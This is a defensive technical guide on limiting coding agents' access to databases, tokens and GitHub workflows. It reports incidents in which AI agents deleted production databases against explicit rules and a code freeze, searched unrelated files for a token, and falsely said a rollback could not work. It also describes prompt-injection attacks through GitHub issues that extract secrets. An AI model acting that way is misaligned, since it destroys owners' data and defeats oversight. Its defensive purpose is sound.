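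### The confused-deputy problem

This problem is much older than language models. In 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a system folder, where it recorded usage statistics. The folder also contained a billing file. A user who had no access to that file told the compiler to save its debugging output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, because it used authority from one party to carry out an instruction from another.

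A coding agent behind a broker is in a similar position. The developer's credential gives it authority, but its instructions can come from anything it reads. In a 2025 case that Ganesan discusses, an attacker planted instructions in an issue on a public GitHub repository. An agent that read the issue copied material from the user's private repositories into a public pull request. The agent used a GitHub MCP server with a single token that covered every repository the user could reach.

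The attacker never needed to see that token. Masking it wouldn't have stopped the agent, which read the private code and published it through valid requests to GitHub, an approved destination. A short-lived token would also have worked for both steps. Claude Code's GitHub proxy would probably have blocked the agent from reading the code, unless the user had attached the private repositories to the session.

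The remedy is to give the agent less authority. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing, human approval for actions such as deletion and publication, and a fixed check, run outside the model, of each request's host, method and path. For the bug fix, a broker could allow the agent only to read the web application's repository and open a pull request there. An injected instruction could still produce a bad pull request, but a reviewer could catch it.

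Checking requests in the broker is difficult because gh sends many of them to a single GitHub address, with the operation in the request body. A rule based on URL paths can't distinguish reading a pull request from merging it, so the broker would have to interpret the body correctly and keep up with changes to GitHub's API.

Giving the broker a token with less access is often simpler. GitHub lets a developer restrict a token to chosen repositories and permissions, and enforces those restrictions no matter which program sends the request. Developers can similarly restrict database accounts and the tokens that automated workflows receive.

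## Restricting what an agent can do to a database

A database checks every statement against the permissions of the account that runs it, whichever program sends it. A developer can therefore give an agent an account that can read only two tables, and that limit will hold even if there is a mistake in the harness. The usual DATABASE_URL doesn't limit the agent this way because it contains the application's own login, which can often change or delete everything in the database.

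### What a connection string contains

A connection string tells a program where a database is and how to log in. For the web application, it might look like this:

```
postgresql://shop_app:example-password@db.example.com:5432/shop?sslmode=require
```

| Part | In the example | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| User | shop_app | Which account's permissions apply |
| Password | example-password | Whether the server accepts the login |
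| Host and port | db.example.com:5432 | Which server the program contacts |
| Database | shop | Which of the server's databases it opens |
| Parameters | sslmode=require | Connection options, here encryption |

Newt DB's *Connection strings* explains that every part of a connection string has a default, so a program can leave any part out. If the password is missing, PostgreSQL's own tools take it from PGPASSWORD or a password file in the home directory. A password file keeps the password out of error messages that print the connection string, but any command with the developer's access can read the file.

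A password can also look different in a connection string than it does elsewhere. Prisma's *Connection URIs* says that special characters need encoding there, so an @ in the password becomes %40. Anyone searching old transcripts and scripts for a leaked password has to look for both forms.

A command has to reach the database server and log in, and the account's permissions then determine what it can do there. Scrubbing, file restrictions and network limits control access to the server. They don't stop an agent with legitimate access from running the wrong statement, which is how two of the three deletions below happened.

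### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

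The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment when it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. A volume is the disk storage that holds a database's files. To delete it, the agent searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. In a single nine-second request, the agent deleted the production volume, and its backups were lost with it.

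The credential was almost certainly a Railway API token, not the AWS key that Smith (2026) describes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*. Crane and Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, both describe a Railway token and publish the same request to Railway's API.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and a developer can restrict a project token to one environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process of creating it didn't make the choice obvious.

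Both may be partly right. These tokens differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab doesn't mention one that can manage domains but not delete volumes. Restricting the token to staging would have protected production, but a token created to manage production's domains could presumably still have deleted production's data.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. The next day, a Saturday, rental customers arrived to collect cars that no longer had bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. It later recovered it, and Abdelwahab reports that the customer has everything back.

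Scrubbing environment variables wouldn't have prevented any of this, because the token was in a file. A restricted PostgreSQL account wouldn't have helped either, because the agent deleted the storage underneath the database and never needed to log in. Blocking reads of the file would have kept the token from the agent, and a network allowlist without Railway's API would have stopped the deletion request.

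Crane says that both Cursor's system prompt and the project's own rules forbade destructive actions, but the agent carried out the deletion anyway. The agent later wrote a "confession" saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is plausible, but a model's account of its own past behavior is weak evidence of the cause.

### Replit and a shared database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. After the deletion, the agent told him that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

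Unlike the agent at PocketOS, Replit's agent didn't have to search for a credential, because it was developing the app against the live app's database. Scrubbing the connection string would have prevented the deletion, but it would also have stopped the agent from running or testing the code it was writing.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. The agent works on a development database, and the published app has its own. This separation protects the live data from a mistaken command even if the agent ignores a freeze. Masad also promised a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes without making them.

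### A production database used as scratch space

In a third case, a destructive command looked harmless. SecurityLab's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) retells a developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's production database, hosted on Supabase, and allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure.

Claude used Prisma, a tool that manages database structure, to compare two versions of the site's schema. For this comparison, Prisma needs a "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds from the project's saved migrations (scripts that change a database's structure). Claude named the production database as the shadow. Prisma reset all 22 tables, deleting the users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the outdated migrations didn't include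 them. The developer had backups and other copies of much of the data, but still had to rebuild part of the site.

SecurityLab recommends manual confirmation for commands that change a schema or delete data. Confirmation might not have helped here, because `prisma migrate diff` sounds like a command that previews changes. A developer would have had to notice the address in one of its options and know what Prisma does to a shadow database.

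| Case | How the agent got access | Would scrubbing have helped? | What would have limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A token in an unrelated file | No | A token restricted to staging |
| Replit | The database it was developing against | Only by stopping the work too | A separate development database |
| The Supabase site | The developer connected it to production | Only by stopping the work too | A separate database, or an account that can't drop tables |

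### A PostgreSQL role that can only read

Some tasks do need production data. An agent investigating why an order went missing may have to see the real orders, but it doesn't have to change them. In PostgreSQL, the developer can create an account, which PostgreSQL calls a role, for such tasks:

```
CREATE ROLE agent_reader LOGIN PASSWORD 'example-password';
GRANT SELECT ON products, orders TO agent_reader;
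```

SELECT is the permission to read. The role can read these two tables but can't change them. The grant works like an allowlist, so if the developer adds a table later, agent_reader can't read it until somebody grants access. The role also can't give itself more permissions.

A read-only session setting looks similar but is much weaker. Suppose the developer instead creates shop_agent, an account with all the application's permissions, and changes one default:

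```
ALTER ROLE shop_agent SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
```

Every transaction (a group of statements that succeed or fail together) now starts in read-only mode, which blocks changes to the schema and to rows in ordinary tables. PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* explains that a client can override this default for a single transaction. A client can also change the default itself during a session, because PostgreSQL treats it as an ordinary setting. The Build's *All Your GUCs in a Row* recommends the setting for a reporting account and says that such an account "cannot write", which is true of a reporting job with fixed queries.

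| Attempted action | agent_reader | shop_agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Read customers | Fails | Succeeds |
| Delete orders | Fails | Fails until the client turns off the setting |
| Drop the orders table | Fails | Fails until the client turns off the setting |

An agent that writes its own SQL could easily turn the read-only setting off. When a write fails, PostgreSQL reports that the transaction is read-only, and an agent trying to finish a task may treat this as a configuration problem to fix. The setting is still worth adding to agent_reader as a backup, as long as the role's permissions already block writes.

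A read replica, a second server that continually copies changes from the main one, gives stronger protection because it refuses ordinary writes whatever account or setting the client uses. It also keeps slow queries from holding up the live application. However, the replica contains the same data as the original, so the role still needs limits on what it can read.

### Row-level security

A SELECT grant covers a whole table or chosen columns. Row-level security adds a condition for each row. The table's owner writes a policy, and PostgreSQL leaves out every row for which the policy's expression isn't true. This one limits the agent to demonstration orders:

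```
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY demo_orders ON orders
  FOR SELECT TO agent_reader
  USING (is_demo);
```

The agent_reader role needs both a grant and a policy because PostgreSQL checks both, as Aalto University's *PostgreSQL Row Level Security* points out. If several ordinary policies apply to the same role, a row has to satisfy only one of them, so a broad policy written for another purpose can undo a narrow one. PostgreSQL's restrictive policies are safer for a firm limit because a row must satisfy all of them.

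Turning on row-level security also affects other accounts. An account with no policy of its own can't read any rows unless it bypasses row-level security. If this applies to shop_app, the shop would appear to have no orders, so the developer should try the change on a development database first.

According to PostgreSQL, superusers and roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute always bypass these policies, and table owners normally do too unless they apply the policies to themselves with a separate FORCE option. The application's account often owns the tables because it created them, so an agent with the application's DATABASE_URL may see every row, even if the policies are well written. Supabase's service keys also bypass row-level security, so the 122 that Apiiro found in published settings files are a more serious exposure than ordinary user keys would be.

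Some policies depend on a session variable, such as the current customer's number, which the application sets after it logs in. This works when the application's code is the only client. But an agent that can run any SQL through the same account can set the variable to another customer's number, so the policy has the same weakness as the read-only setting.

### Functions that write for a reader

A role with only SELECT can still change data through a function. By default, a PostgreSQL function runs with the caller's permissions, so if agent_reader calls one that deletes old orders, the deletion fails. A "security definer" function runs with its owner's permissions, so the same deletion succeeds. Developers use such functions to let an account perform one action without giving it general write access.

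The call can look like an ordinary query, for example `SELECT archive_old_orders();`. A tool that accepts only statements starting with SELECT would let it through. Postgres Weekly's *"Read-Only" Mode for PostgreSQL* describes sending read-only queries to a different server, and it counts a SELECT as read-only only if it doesn't call functions that modify data.

These functions can also return data that the caller can't read directly. PostgreSQL lets every role call a new function by default, so creating agent_reader isn't enough. The developer should also list the database's security definer functions, revoke the default permission to call them, and grant it only to the accounts that need it. A read-only transaction also blocks writes made by these functions, which is the best reason to add that setting to agent_reader, but it doesn't stop them from returning data.

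### Personal data in query results

Read-only access prevents damage to the data but not disclosure. An agent may select a table's first ten rows to learn how the table is organized. If the table contains customer records, ten people's names and addresses enter the model's context and go to the model provider. A filter that looks for keys would not detect this, because no credential is involved.

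With column permissions, the developer can grant SELECT on an order's number, date and status but not on the delivery address. A view, which is a saved query that behaves like a table, can restrict the data further by showing only totals or the first part of a postcode. The agent can read the view without access to the table behind it.

Free-text columns are the hardest to limit. A customer's message might contain a phone number, a medical detail or text written to manipulate the agent. If the agent can also post to a public service, an injected instruction in a support message could make it copy other rows there, using only the read access it was supposed to have.

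### Development databases and masked copies

A development database should be on a different server from the production one, or at least have accounts whose passwords don't work in production. Giving the environments different names isn't enough. PocketOS had a staging environment, but Railway's broad tokens let the agent reach across environments, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

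Made-up data is the safest content, and a script can generate it. It can also be too tidy. Real tables contain customers with no surname, orders from before the last redesign and millions of rows, and a bug may appear only with these. Teams therefore often use a masked copy of production, in which invented values replace the personal ones. (This is unrelated to credential masking.)

The replacement has to be consistent, with each customer given the same invented email address in every table, so that queries across tables still work. It also has to happen before the copy reaches the agent's machine. Removing names may not be enough, because a rare combination of postcode, birth date and purchases can still identify someone. Deleting free text is safer than trying to clean it. If production tables store API keys or login tokens, the script has to remove those too.

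Railway also lets administrators hide an environment's variables and settings from ordinary team members, who can still deploy to it. This helps in a larger team, but in a small company the person running the agent is probably an administrator, so an agent with that person's login would have administrator access.

### Reviewed migrations

An agent often has to change a database's structure, for example by adding a column for a new feature. It can write a migration and test it on the development database. A person then reviews the migration, and a deployment job runs it in production with a credential that the agent never receives.

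The review should look for lost data as well as errors. Some tools rename a column by dropping the old one and adding an empty one. The tests may still pass, because they create their own rows after the migration runs, while production loses everything in the old column. Running the migration on a recent masked copy and comparing the number of filled-in values before and after would reveal the loss.

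Replit's separation of development and production needs the same care, because publishing an app applies the development database's structural changes to production. A column dropped in development can still be lost from the live data once the app is published. Review wouldn't have caught the Prisma accident, because Claude wasn't deploying a migration when it reset the database. Only keeping the production address and password away from the agent would have prevented it.

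### Backups the agent can't delete

A backup protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. According to Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps separate offsite copies for disasters. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy the recovery used. Either way, PocketOS needed Railway's help to restore it.

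Railway has since changed its API to match its dashboard, so that a deleted volume and its backups stay recoverable for 48 hours. The delay can be confusing. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the customer meirelon saw a deleted volume still listed, concluded that the deletion had failed and kept repeating it. An agent could make the same mistake. Railway emails a link for canceling the deletion, which helps only if somebody reads the email within two days.

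In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked what would change after the PocketOS incident. One customer replied that they had added a separate backup to their project, in addition to Railway's own. Another thought people would be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key in a random file. Scanners find many keys on developers' laptops, so the separate backup seems the better plan.

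Keeping backups in separate storage isn't enough by itself. Suppose the web application copies its database to Amazon's storage every night. If the Amazon key pair in the developer's shell can delete those copies, an agent with the key can too. The backup job should write to an account that the developer's everyday credentials can't change. Amazon's storage can also lock a file for a fixed period, so that even a valid key can't delete it early.

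The age of the newest backup determines how much work is lost. PocketOS had a backup out of the agent's reach, but it was three months old. A team should also restore a backup occasionally, because a failed backup job can go unnoticed until someone needs the backup.

### Databases and Claude Code's sandbox

Even after a developer creates agent_reader, the agent may be unable to log in, because most database drivers don't use the sandbox's proxy. Claude Code directs programs to the proxy with variables such as HTTP_PROXY, which tools like curl and npm follow. A driver that ignores these variables has no other way out of the sandbox. On Linux, the command runs in a network namespace with no outside connection, and on macOS, the sandbox normally blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.

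According to Anthropic, the error from a database driver that doesn't use the proxy looks like a broken network or a failed name lookup, whereas a program that uses the proxy gets a prompt or a 403 response when the host it's connecting to isn't allowed. Allowing the host doesn't fix the driver's error.

PostgreSQL connections are also hard to filter by domain name. Vercel explains that a web request shows the domain at the start of its encrypted connection, but a PostgreSQL client connects unencrypted and then upgrades to encryption. Vercel's sandbox used to reject such connections under domain-based rules. Its firewall now recognizes PostgreSQL's opening messages, waits for the upgrade and then checks the domain.

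A script that runs outside Claude Code's sandbox can still connect to the database. Anthropic's example adds an ask rule so the developer can review the script before each run. The script should log in as agent_reader or use a development database.

In *Claude Code Sandbox*, the software company makandra connects to a database on the same machine through a Unix socket instead of the network. Its configuration lets sandboxed commands use every Unix socket on the system. makandra accepts this risk because Claude otherwise can't run the tests or has to leave the sandbox more often. That is reasonable on a machine with little else to reach, but the setting also exposes the SSH agent and, if Docker is installed, possibly the whole machine. On macOS, Anthropic offers a narrower setting that lets a developer allow only specific socket paths, such as PostgreSQL's. Linux doesn't support this because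 its filter can't distinguish sockets by path.

### Why masking can't supply a database password

Claude Code can mask just the password inside DATABASE_URL and leave the rest readable, but its proxy can't insert the real password when the agent connects over PostgreSQL's protocol. The proxy substitutes credentials only in HTTPS requests that it decrypts or, if the developer allows it, in unencrypted HTTP requests. A PostgreSQL login is neither, so even if a driver reached the server, it would send the placeholder and the login would fail. The proxy described in Docker's *Manage credentials* has a similar limit because it works by overwriting the authentication header of HTTPS requests.

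Even a proxy that could read PostgreSQL's messages would have to carry out the login itself. In SCRAM, the login method that current versions use by default, the client never sends the password. It uses the password to calculate a reply to a challenge from the server, much as a program signs a request to Amazon.

Masking can work for a database that accepts queries over HTTPS with a key in the header, as Supabase's does. For an ordinary PostgreSQL connection, the developer can run a broker that supports the PostgreSQL protocol, or an MCP server outside the sandbox that logs in and gives the agent a query tool. Both hide the password, but the agent can still do whatever their database account allows, so they should also log in as agent_reader. Once the account can read only two tables of harmless data, hiding its password matters much less.

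## Secrets in automated repository workflows

Narrow permissions matter even more when nobody is watching the agent. Many projects on GitHub run coding agents automatically, for example to label each new bug report or review each pull request. These agents hold the project's credentials, and in a public repository anyone with a GitHub account can write text that the agents will read.

### How an issue starts an agent

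GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs jobs defined in workflow files in a project's repository. Each file also specifies the events that start the workflow. GitHub normally runs each job on a fresh virtual machine, called a runner, and discards the machine afterward. According to Microsoft (2026), a runner may hold cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages, API keys for outside services, and GITHUB_TOKEN, which GitHub creates for each job.

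The project's administrators store the other secrets in the repository's settings. GitHub passes one of these to a job only if the workflow file names it. However, if the file sets a secret as an environment variable for the whole workflow, every job receives it, including those that don't need it.

When somebody reports a bug, a typical workflow runs like this:

1. The new issue triggers the workflow, and GitHub starts a runner.
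2. The workflow copies the repository to the runner and sets the credentials.
3. A program such as claude-code-action, which runs Claude Code inside GitHub Actions, builds a prompt from the project's instructions and the text of the issue.
4. The harness runs the commands that the model requests. Nobody is there to approve them, so the configuration has to approve some in advance.
5. The agent uses the GitHub token to add a label, post a comment or propose a change.

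GitHub has long protected projects against strangers' code. When a pull request comes from a fork (a separate copy of the repository), an ordinary pull-request workflow gets a read-only token and none of the project's other secrets. Workflows triggered by an issue or a comment have no such restriction. This made sense when the text of an issue was only data, but an agent may follow that text as an instruction.

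Microsoft has seen people try to manipulate AI agents through issues in public repositories. One issue contained instructions in an HTML comment, which a browser hides but a model reads. Another, on a fork of a large documentation project, posed as a feature request. The project's bot opened a pull request that would have stolen site visitors' session tokens if merged. Microsoft believes the author was using the fork to test what works.

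### Novee's tests of the vendors' own workflows

Elad Meged of the security company Novee tested workflows that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run in their own repositories, and presented the results at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. According to *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026), Meged used the default configurations so that the vendors couldn't blame user error. In all three cases, an attack could start from a single GitHub issue.

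| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Claude Code answers when somebody mentions it in an issue | Gemini CLI sorts every new issue | Codex looks for duplicate issues |
| Exposed credentials | GitHub token, Anthropic key and the workflow's other secrets | GitHub token and Gemini key | GitHub token |
| Missing boundary | Pre-approved tools could do more than the harness assumed | Commands could read their parent process's environment | Two agent runs shared a folder |
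| Fix | Fewer approved tools, then two more patches | Stricter rules on trusted folders and approved tools | Separate jobs with separate copies of the repository |

Anthropic needed three rounds of fixes. According to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes on the talk, the first flaw let an attacker use an issue to run code on the runner. SC Media reports that an attacker could also have modified the repository. Anthropic removed most shell commands from the workflow, but Meged found that Claude could still read files outside the project, including the one with the runner's secrets. Anthropic first replied that the limit on reading was never meant as a security barrier. It then closed the channel Meged had used to extract the secrets, but he found another.

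In *Black Hat 2026*, Underhill (2026) links CVE-2026-54316, an entry in the public vulnerability catalog, to code execution on the runner. The entry, MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), covers only the last flaw, which allowed web requests to send out files, environment variables or command output. Anthropic fixed that flaw in Claude Code 2.1.163. A June 23 assessment lists no known exploitation, but it dates from six weeks before the talk made the details widely known.

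Google's harness scrubbed the GitHub token and the Gemini key from the environment before starting a command, but the command could still read them from the harness's process because both ran in the same process namespace. According to the notes, the token allowed changes to a repository with more than 100,000 stars, whose code many people install. Google rated the flaw 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

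According to Google's April 24 advisory, which GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces, Gemini CLI no longer trusts a project's folder automatically when it runs unattended, and it now enforces the list of approved tools even in the mode that skips all prompts. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Google's warning that some workflows may fail silently until their owners update the list. The security company Corgea's copy of the advisory credits Pillar Security as well as Novee. It adds that Google's action installs the newest version by default, so projects that pinned an older version are the most likely to lack the fix.

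As the advisory describes them, the two changes limit which commands an attacker can get the agent to run, but they leave the credentials in the harness's process. A project that approves a command that can open any file may therefore still expose those credentials, unless something else isolates the processes.

OpenAI's workflow was designed to separate reading from writing. One run of Codex read the issue and classified it, a fixed check examined the classification, and a second run applied the label with a GitHub token. But both runs worked in the same folder, so the first could leave instructions in AGENTS.md that the second would load as its own. According to the notes, the first run had no tools, yet it wrote a file, so that restriction cannot have been enforced. OpenAI then split the workflow into two jobs, made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to the protected files.

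Three workflows are too few to show how often such flaws occur, and Meged chose targets that would make an impression. Still, these companies know their agents better than almost any customer does, so an ordinary project that accepted the defaults is unlikely to have done much better. The OpenAI result applies less widely than the others because the flaw was in how OpenAI set up its own workflow. But Underhill reports that other projects with several agent runs in one workspace may have the same weakness.

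### Automatic scrubbing in claude-code-action

By default, claude-code-action responds only to people with write access to the repository. The notes on Meged's talk don't explain how a stranger's issue got past that check. A project can turn off the check with the allowed_non_write_users option, which accepts a list of names or an asterisk for everybody. Issue triage usually needs this option because most bug reports come from strangers. The action's *Security* page calls the option a significant risk and recommends it only for jobs with very limited permissions, such as labeling issues. Tenki, which sells an automated code reviewer, points out that Anthropic's own example of a triage workflow used the asterisk.

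Since version 1.0.77 of the action, this option also turns on Claude Code's scrub setting, CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB. Anthropic explains that an attacker could otherwise use a malicious issue to trick Claude into running a command that reads and leaks ANTHROPIC_API_KEY. On Linux runners with the sandboxing program bubblewrap, the commands also get process isolation. A project can opt out by setting the variable to 0.

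The harness still holds ANTHROPIC_API_KEY, and Microsoft's researchers got the key through the Read tool, which the scrubbing doesn't cover. The scrubbing was on because their test workflow let users without write access start it. GitHub hides credentials in logs and comments when it recognizes them, but it didn't recognize the key because the model had printed it in an altered form. Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, and on May 5 Anthropic released version 2.1.128, in which the Read tool can no longer read the sensitive files in /proc.

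Whether scrubbing turns on automatically depends on who may start the workflow, regardless of whose text the agent reads. Suppose a project keeps the default, so only maintainers can call Claude. A stranger opens an issue, and a maintainer replies, "@claude, can you look into this?" Claude then reads the stranger's text in a job where scrubbing hasn't been turned on. A project that uses Claude this way should set the variable to 1 itself.

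### The repository token

Anthropic's release note says that the scrubbing removes Anthropic and cloud credentials. It doesn't mention the GitHub token, which a triage agent needs to label issues with gh. In an excerpt that GMO Flatt Security published, Anthropic's own triage workflow passes GITHUB_TOKEN to the agent as GH_TOKEN. A developer should therefore assume that the agent's commands can read this token, and limit the token's permissions.

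A permissions block in the workflow file sets those limits. It gives "read" or "write" access to code, issues, pull requests and other parts of the repository, and GitHub denies any access the block leaves out. According to the action's documentation, projects that admit strangers should always supply this token through the github_token input, because the token has only the job's declared permissions and expires when the job ends. A personal access token could instead cover every repository its owner can access and remain valid for months.

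A job with the "id-token: write" permission can request a signed statement from GitHub that identifies its workflow and repository. If the project supplies no token, the action sends this statement to Anthropic and receives a token for the Claude GitHub App. Tenki says that this token can read and write code, issues, pull requests and workflows, and that anyone who steals the job's credentials for requesting the statement can make the same exchange.

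This makes some permissions blocks misleading. A sample workflow that StepSecurity published in 2025 gives Claude read access to code, pull requests and issues, along with "id-token: write". A reviewer could easily mistake the job for read-only, but the exchange can give it a token with write access. Projects that let users without write access trigger Claude have to supply their own token, because allowed_non_write_users doesn't work with the app. They can therefore usually delete the id-token line.

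A copy of the token may also be on the runner's disk, because the standard action for copying a repository there saves the token for later git commands unless the workflow sets `persist-credentials` to `false`.

Even a narrow permission can be broader than the task. GitHub has no permission for labels alone, so a triage job gets "issues: write", which also covers editing issues, closing them and posting comments. Claude Code can limit how many times the agent calls a particular script in one run. If the agent can change issues only through a script that sets labels, and can call it only twice, an injected instruction can't make it relabel the whole tracker. But the harness enforces this limit, so a command that reads the token could bypass it by contacting GitHub directly.

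### GitHub Agentic Workflows

Microsoft recommends the design of GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents in Actions. A developer describes the task in a Markdown file with a short configuration block, and a compiler turns the file into an ordinary workflow with several jobs. The agent runs in a job that doesn't write to the repository. It produces a structured request, such as "add the label bug to this issue", which a separate job checks and carries out. GitHub calls these requests safe outputs.

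GitHub's *Token Reference*, as of March 2026, lists a separate credential for each component:

| Component | Credential | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ANTHROPIC_API_KEY, or another provider's key | Requests to the model |
| GitHub MCP server | GH_AW_GITHUB_MCP_SERVER_TOKEN | The agent's access to GitHub's data |
| Safe outputs job | A token set for each type of output | Creating issues, comments and pull requests |

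The two GitHub tokens are optional, and the fallback rules can undo the separation. If a project hasn't set a token for the MCP server or the safe outputs job, the workflow uses a general token, GH_AW_GITHUB_TOKEN, instead. If a developer creates only the general token and gives it write access so that safe outputs work, the MCP server in the agent's job gets write access too.

Setting no extra tokens is safer because both components then use GITHUB_TOKEN. GitHub creates a new one for each job with that job's permissions, so the agent's copy can be read-only while the other component's copy can write. The built-in token can't do some tasks, such as reading other repositories. For these, a project can install a GitHub App. The app's tokens take precedence over all the others, carry only the job's permissions and stop working when the run ends, even if it fails.

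A workflow can also receive an MCP server token that nobody meant to give it. GitHub calls GH_AW_GITHUB_MCP_SERVER_TOKEN a "magic secret" because the compiler uses it whenever it exists in the repository's settings, even if the workflow's configuration doesn't mention it. A token added for one agent would presumably be available to agents added later too.

Changes made with GITHUB_TOKEN also don't start other workflows, so a pull request that an agent opens with it can't start a second job that holds more secrets. But this also stops the project's tests from running on that pull request. GitHub lets a project run the tests anyway by adding another token, which can write to the repository's code.

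The agent's job still needs a key to call the model. With GitHub's own Copilot as the model, the key can be a token whose only permission is to make Copilot requests, so someone who stole it could use up a Copilot allowance but couldn't read or change the code. An Anthropic or OpenAI key isn't tied to the repository and works from anywhere until someone revokes it.

Separating the jobs doesn't make the agent's requests trustworthy. The pull request on the documentation fork would have been a valid safe output, because that bot was meant to open pull requests. A person still has to read what the agent proposes before merging it.

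### One issue-triage job

Suppose the web application's repository is public and has a workflow that uses Claude to label each new issue. The developer copied the permissions from another workflow, so GITHUB_TOKEN can write to code, issues and pull requests, and the job can request an identity statement. The workflow file also sets the Amazon key pair for the whole workflow, because another job needs it to upload files.

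The developer then turns on scrubbing, next reduces the token's permissions to "issues: write", and finally splits the job in two.

| Secret | At first | After scrubbing | After narrowing permissions | After splitting the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTHROPIC_API_KEY | Harness and commands | Harness only | Harness only | Harness only, in the agent's job |
| Amazon key pair | Harness and commands | Harness only | Harness only | Not in either job |
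| GITHUB_TOKEN | Can change code, issues and pull requests | Can change code, issues and pull requests | Can change issues | Agent's job can read issues; labeling job can change them |
| Credentials for the identity statement | Present | May still be present | Absent | Absent |

Scrubbing protects the two credentials that are most valuable outside GitHub, but an injected instruction could still make the agent push code with the GitHub token unless the developer narrows the token's permissions. The Amazon keys remain in the harness until the developer moves them from the top of the workflow file to the job that uploads files. The developer could have done this from the start, since it requires no agent-specific setting.

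After the second change, the job still breaks what Microsoft calls the Agents Rule of Two, under which an automated agent should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. This agent reads strangers' issues, runs in a harness that holds an API key, and can post public comments. If there were another flaw like the one in the Read tool, the agent could publish the key in a comment.

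In outline, the split workflow looks like this:

```
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]

permissions: {}

jobs:
  classify:
    permissions:
      issues: read
    # The agent reads the issue and outputs one label.

  apply_label:
    needs: classify
    permissions:
      issues: write
    # A fixed script checks the label and applies it.
```

The empty block at the top removes every permission, and each job then declares the ones it needs. Anyone can read the issues of a public repository, so an attacker would now gain almost nothing by stealing the agent's token. The second job has the useful token but doesn't run a model.

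The script in the second job should accept only labels from a fixed list and take the issue number from GitHub's event data, not from the agent. Otherwise, one malicious issue could change the labels on others. OpenAI's experience is a reason to pass only the label between the jobs, and no files.

An injected instruction can at most make the second job choose the wrong label. The first job still holds the Anthropic key, and a read-only GitHub token doesn't stop the agent from sending data to other websites. The developer should therefore also turn off the agent's web tools and restrict the runner's network access. Microsoft advises watching for unusual activity and using a separate key for each workflow. If this workflow's key leaks, the developer can then revoke it and interrupt only issue labeling.
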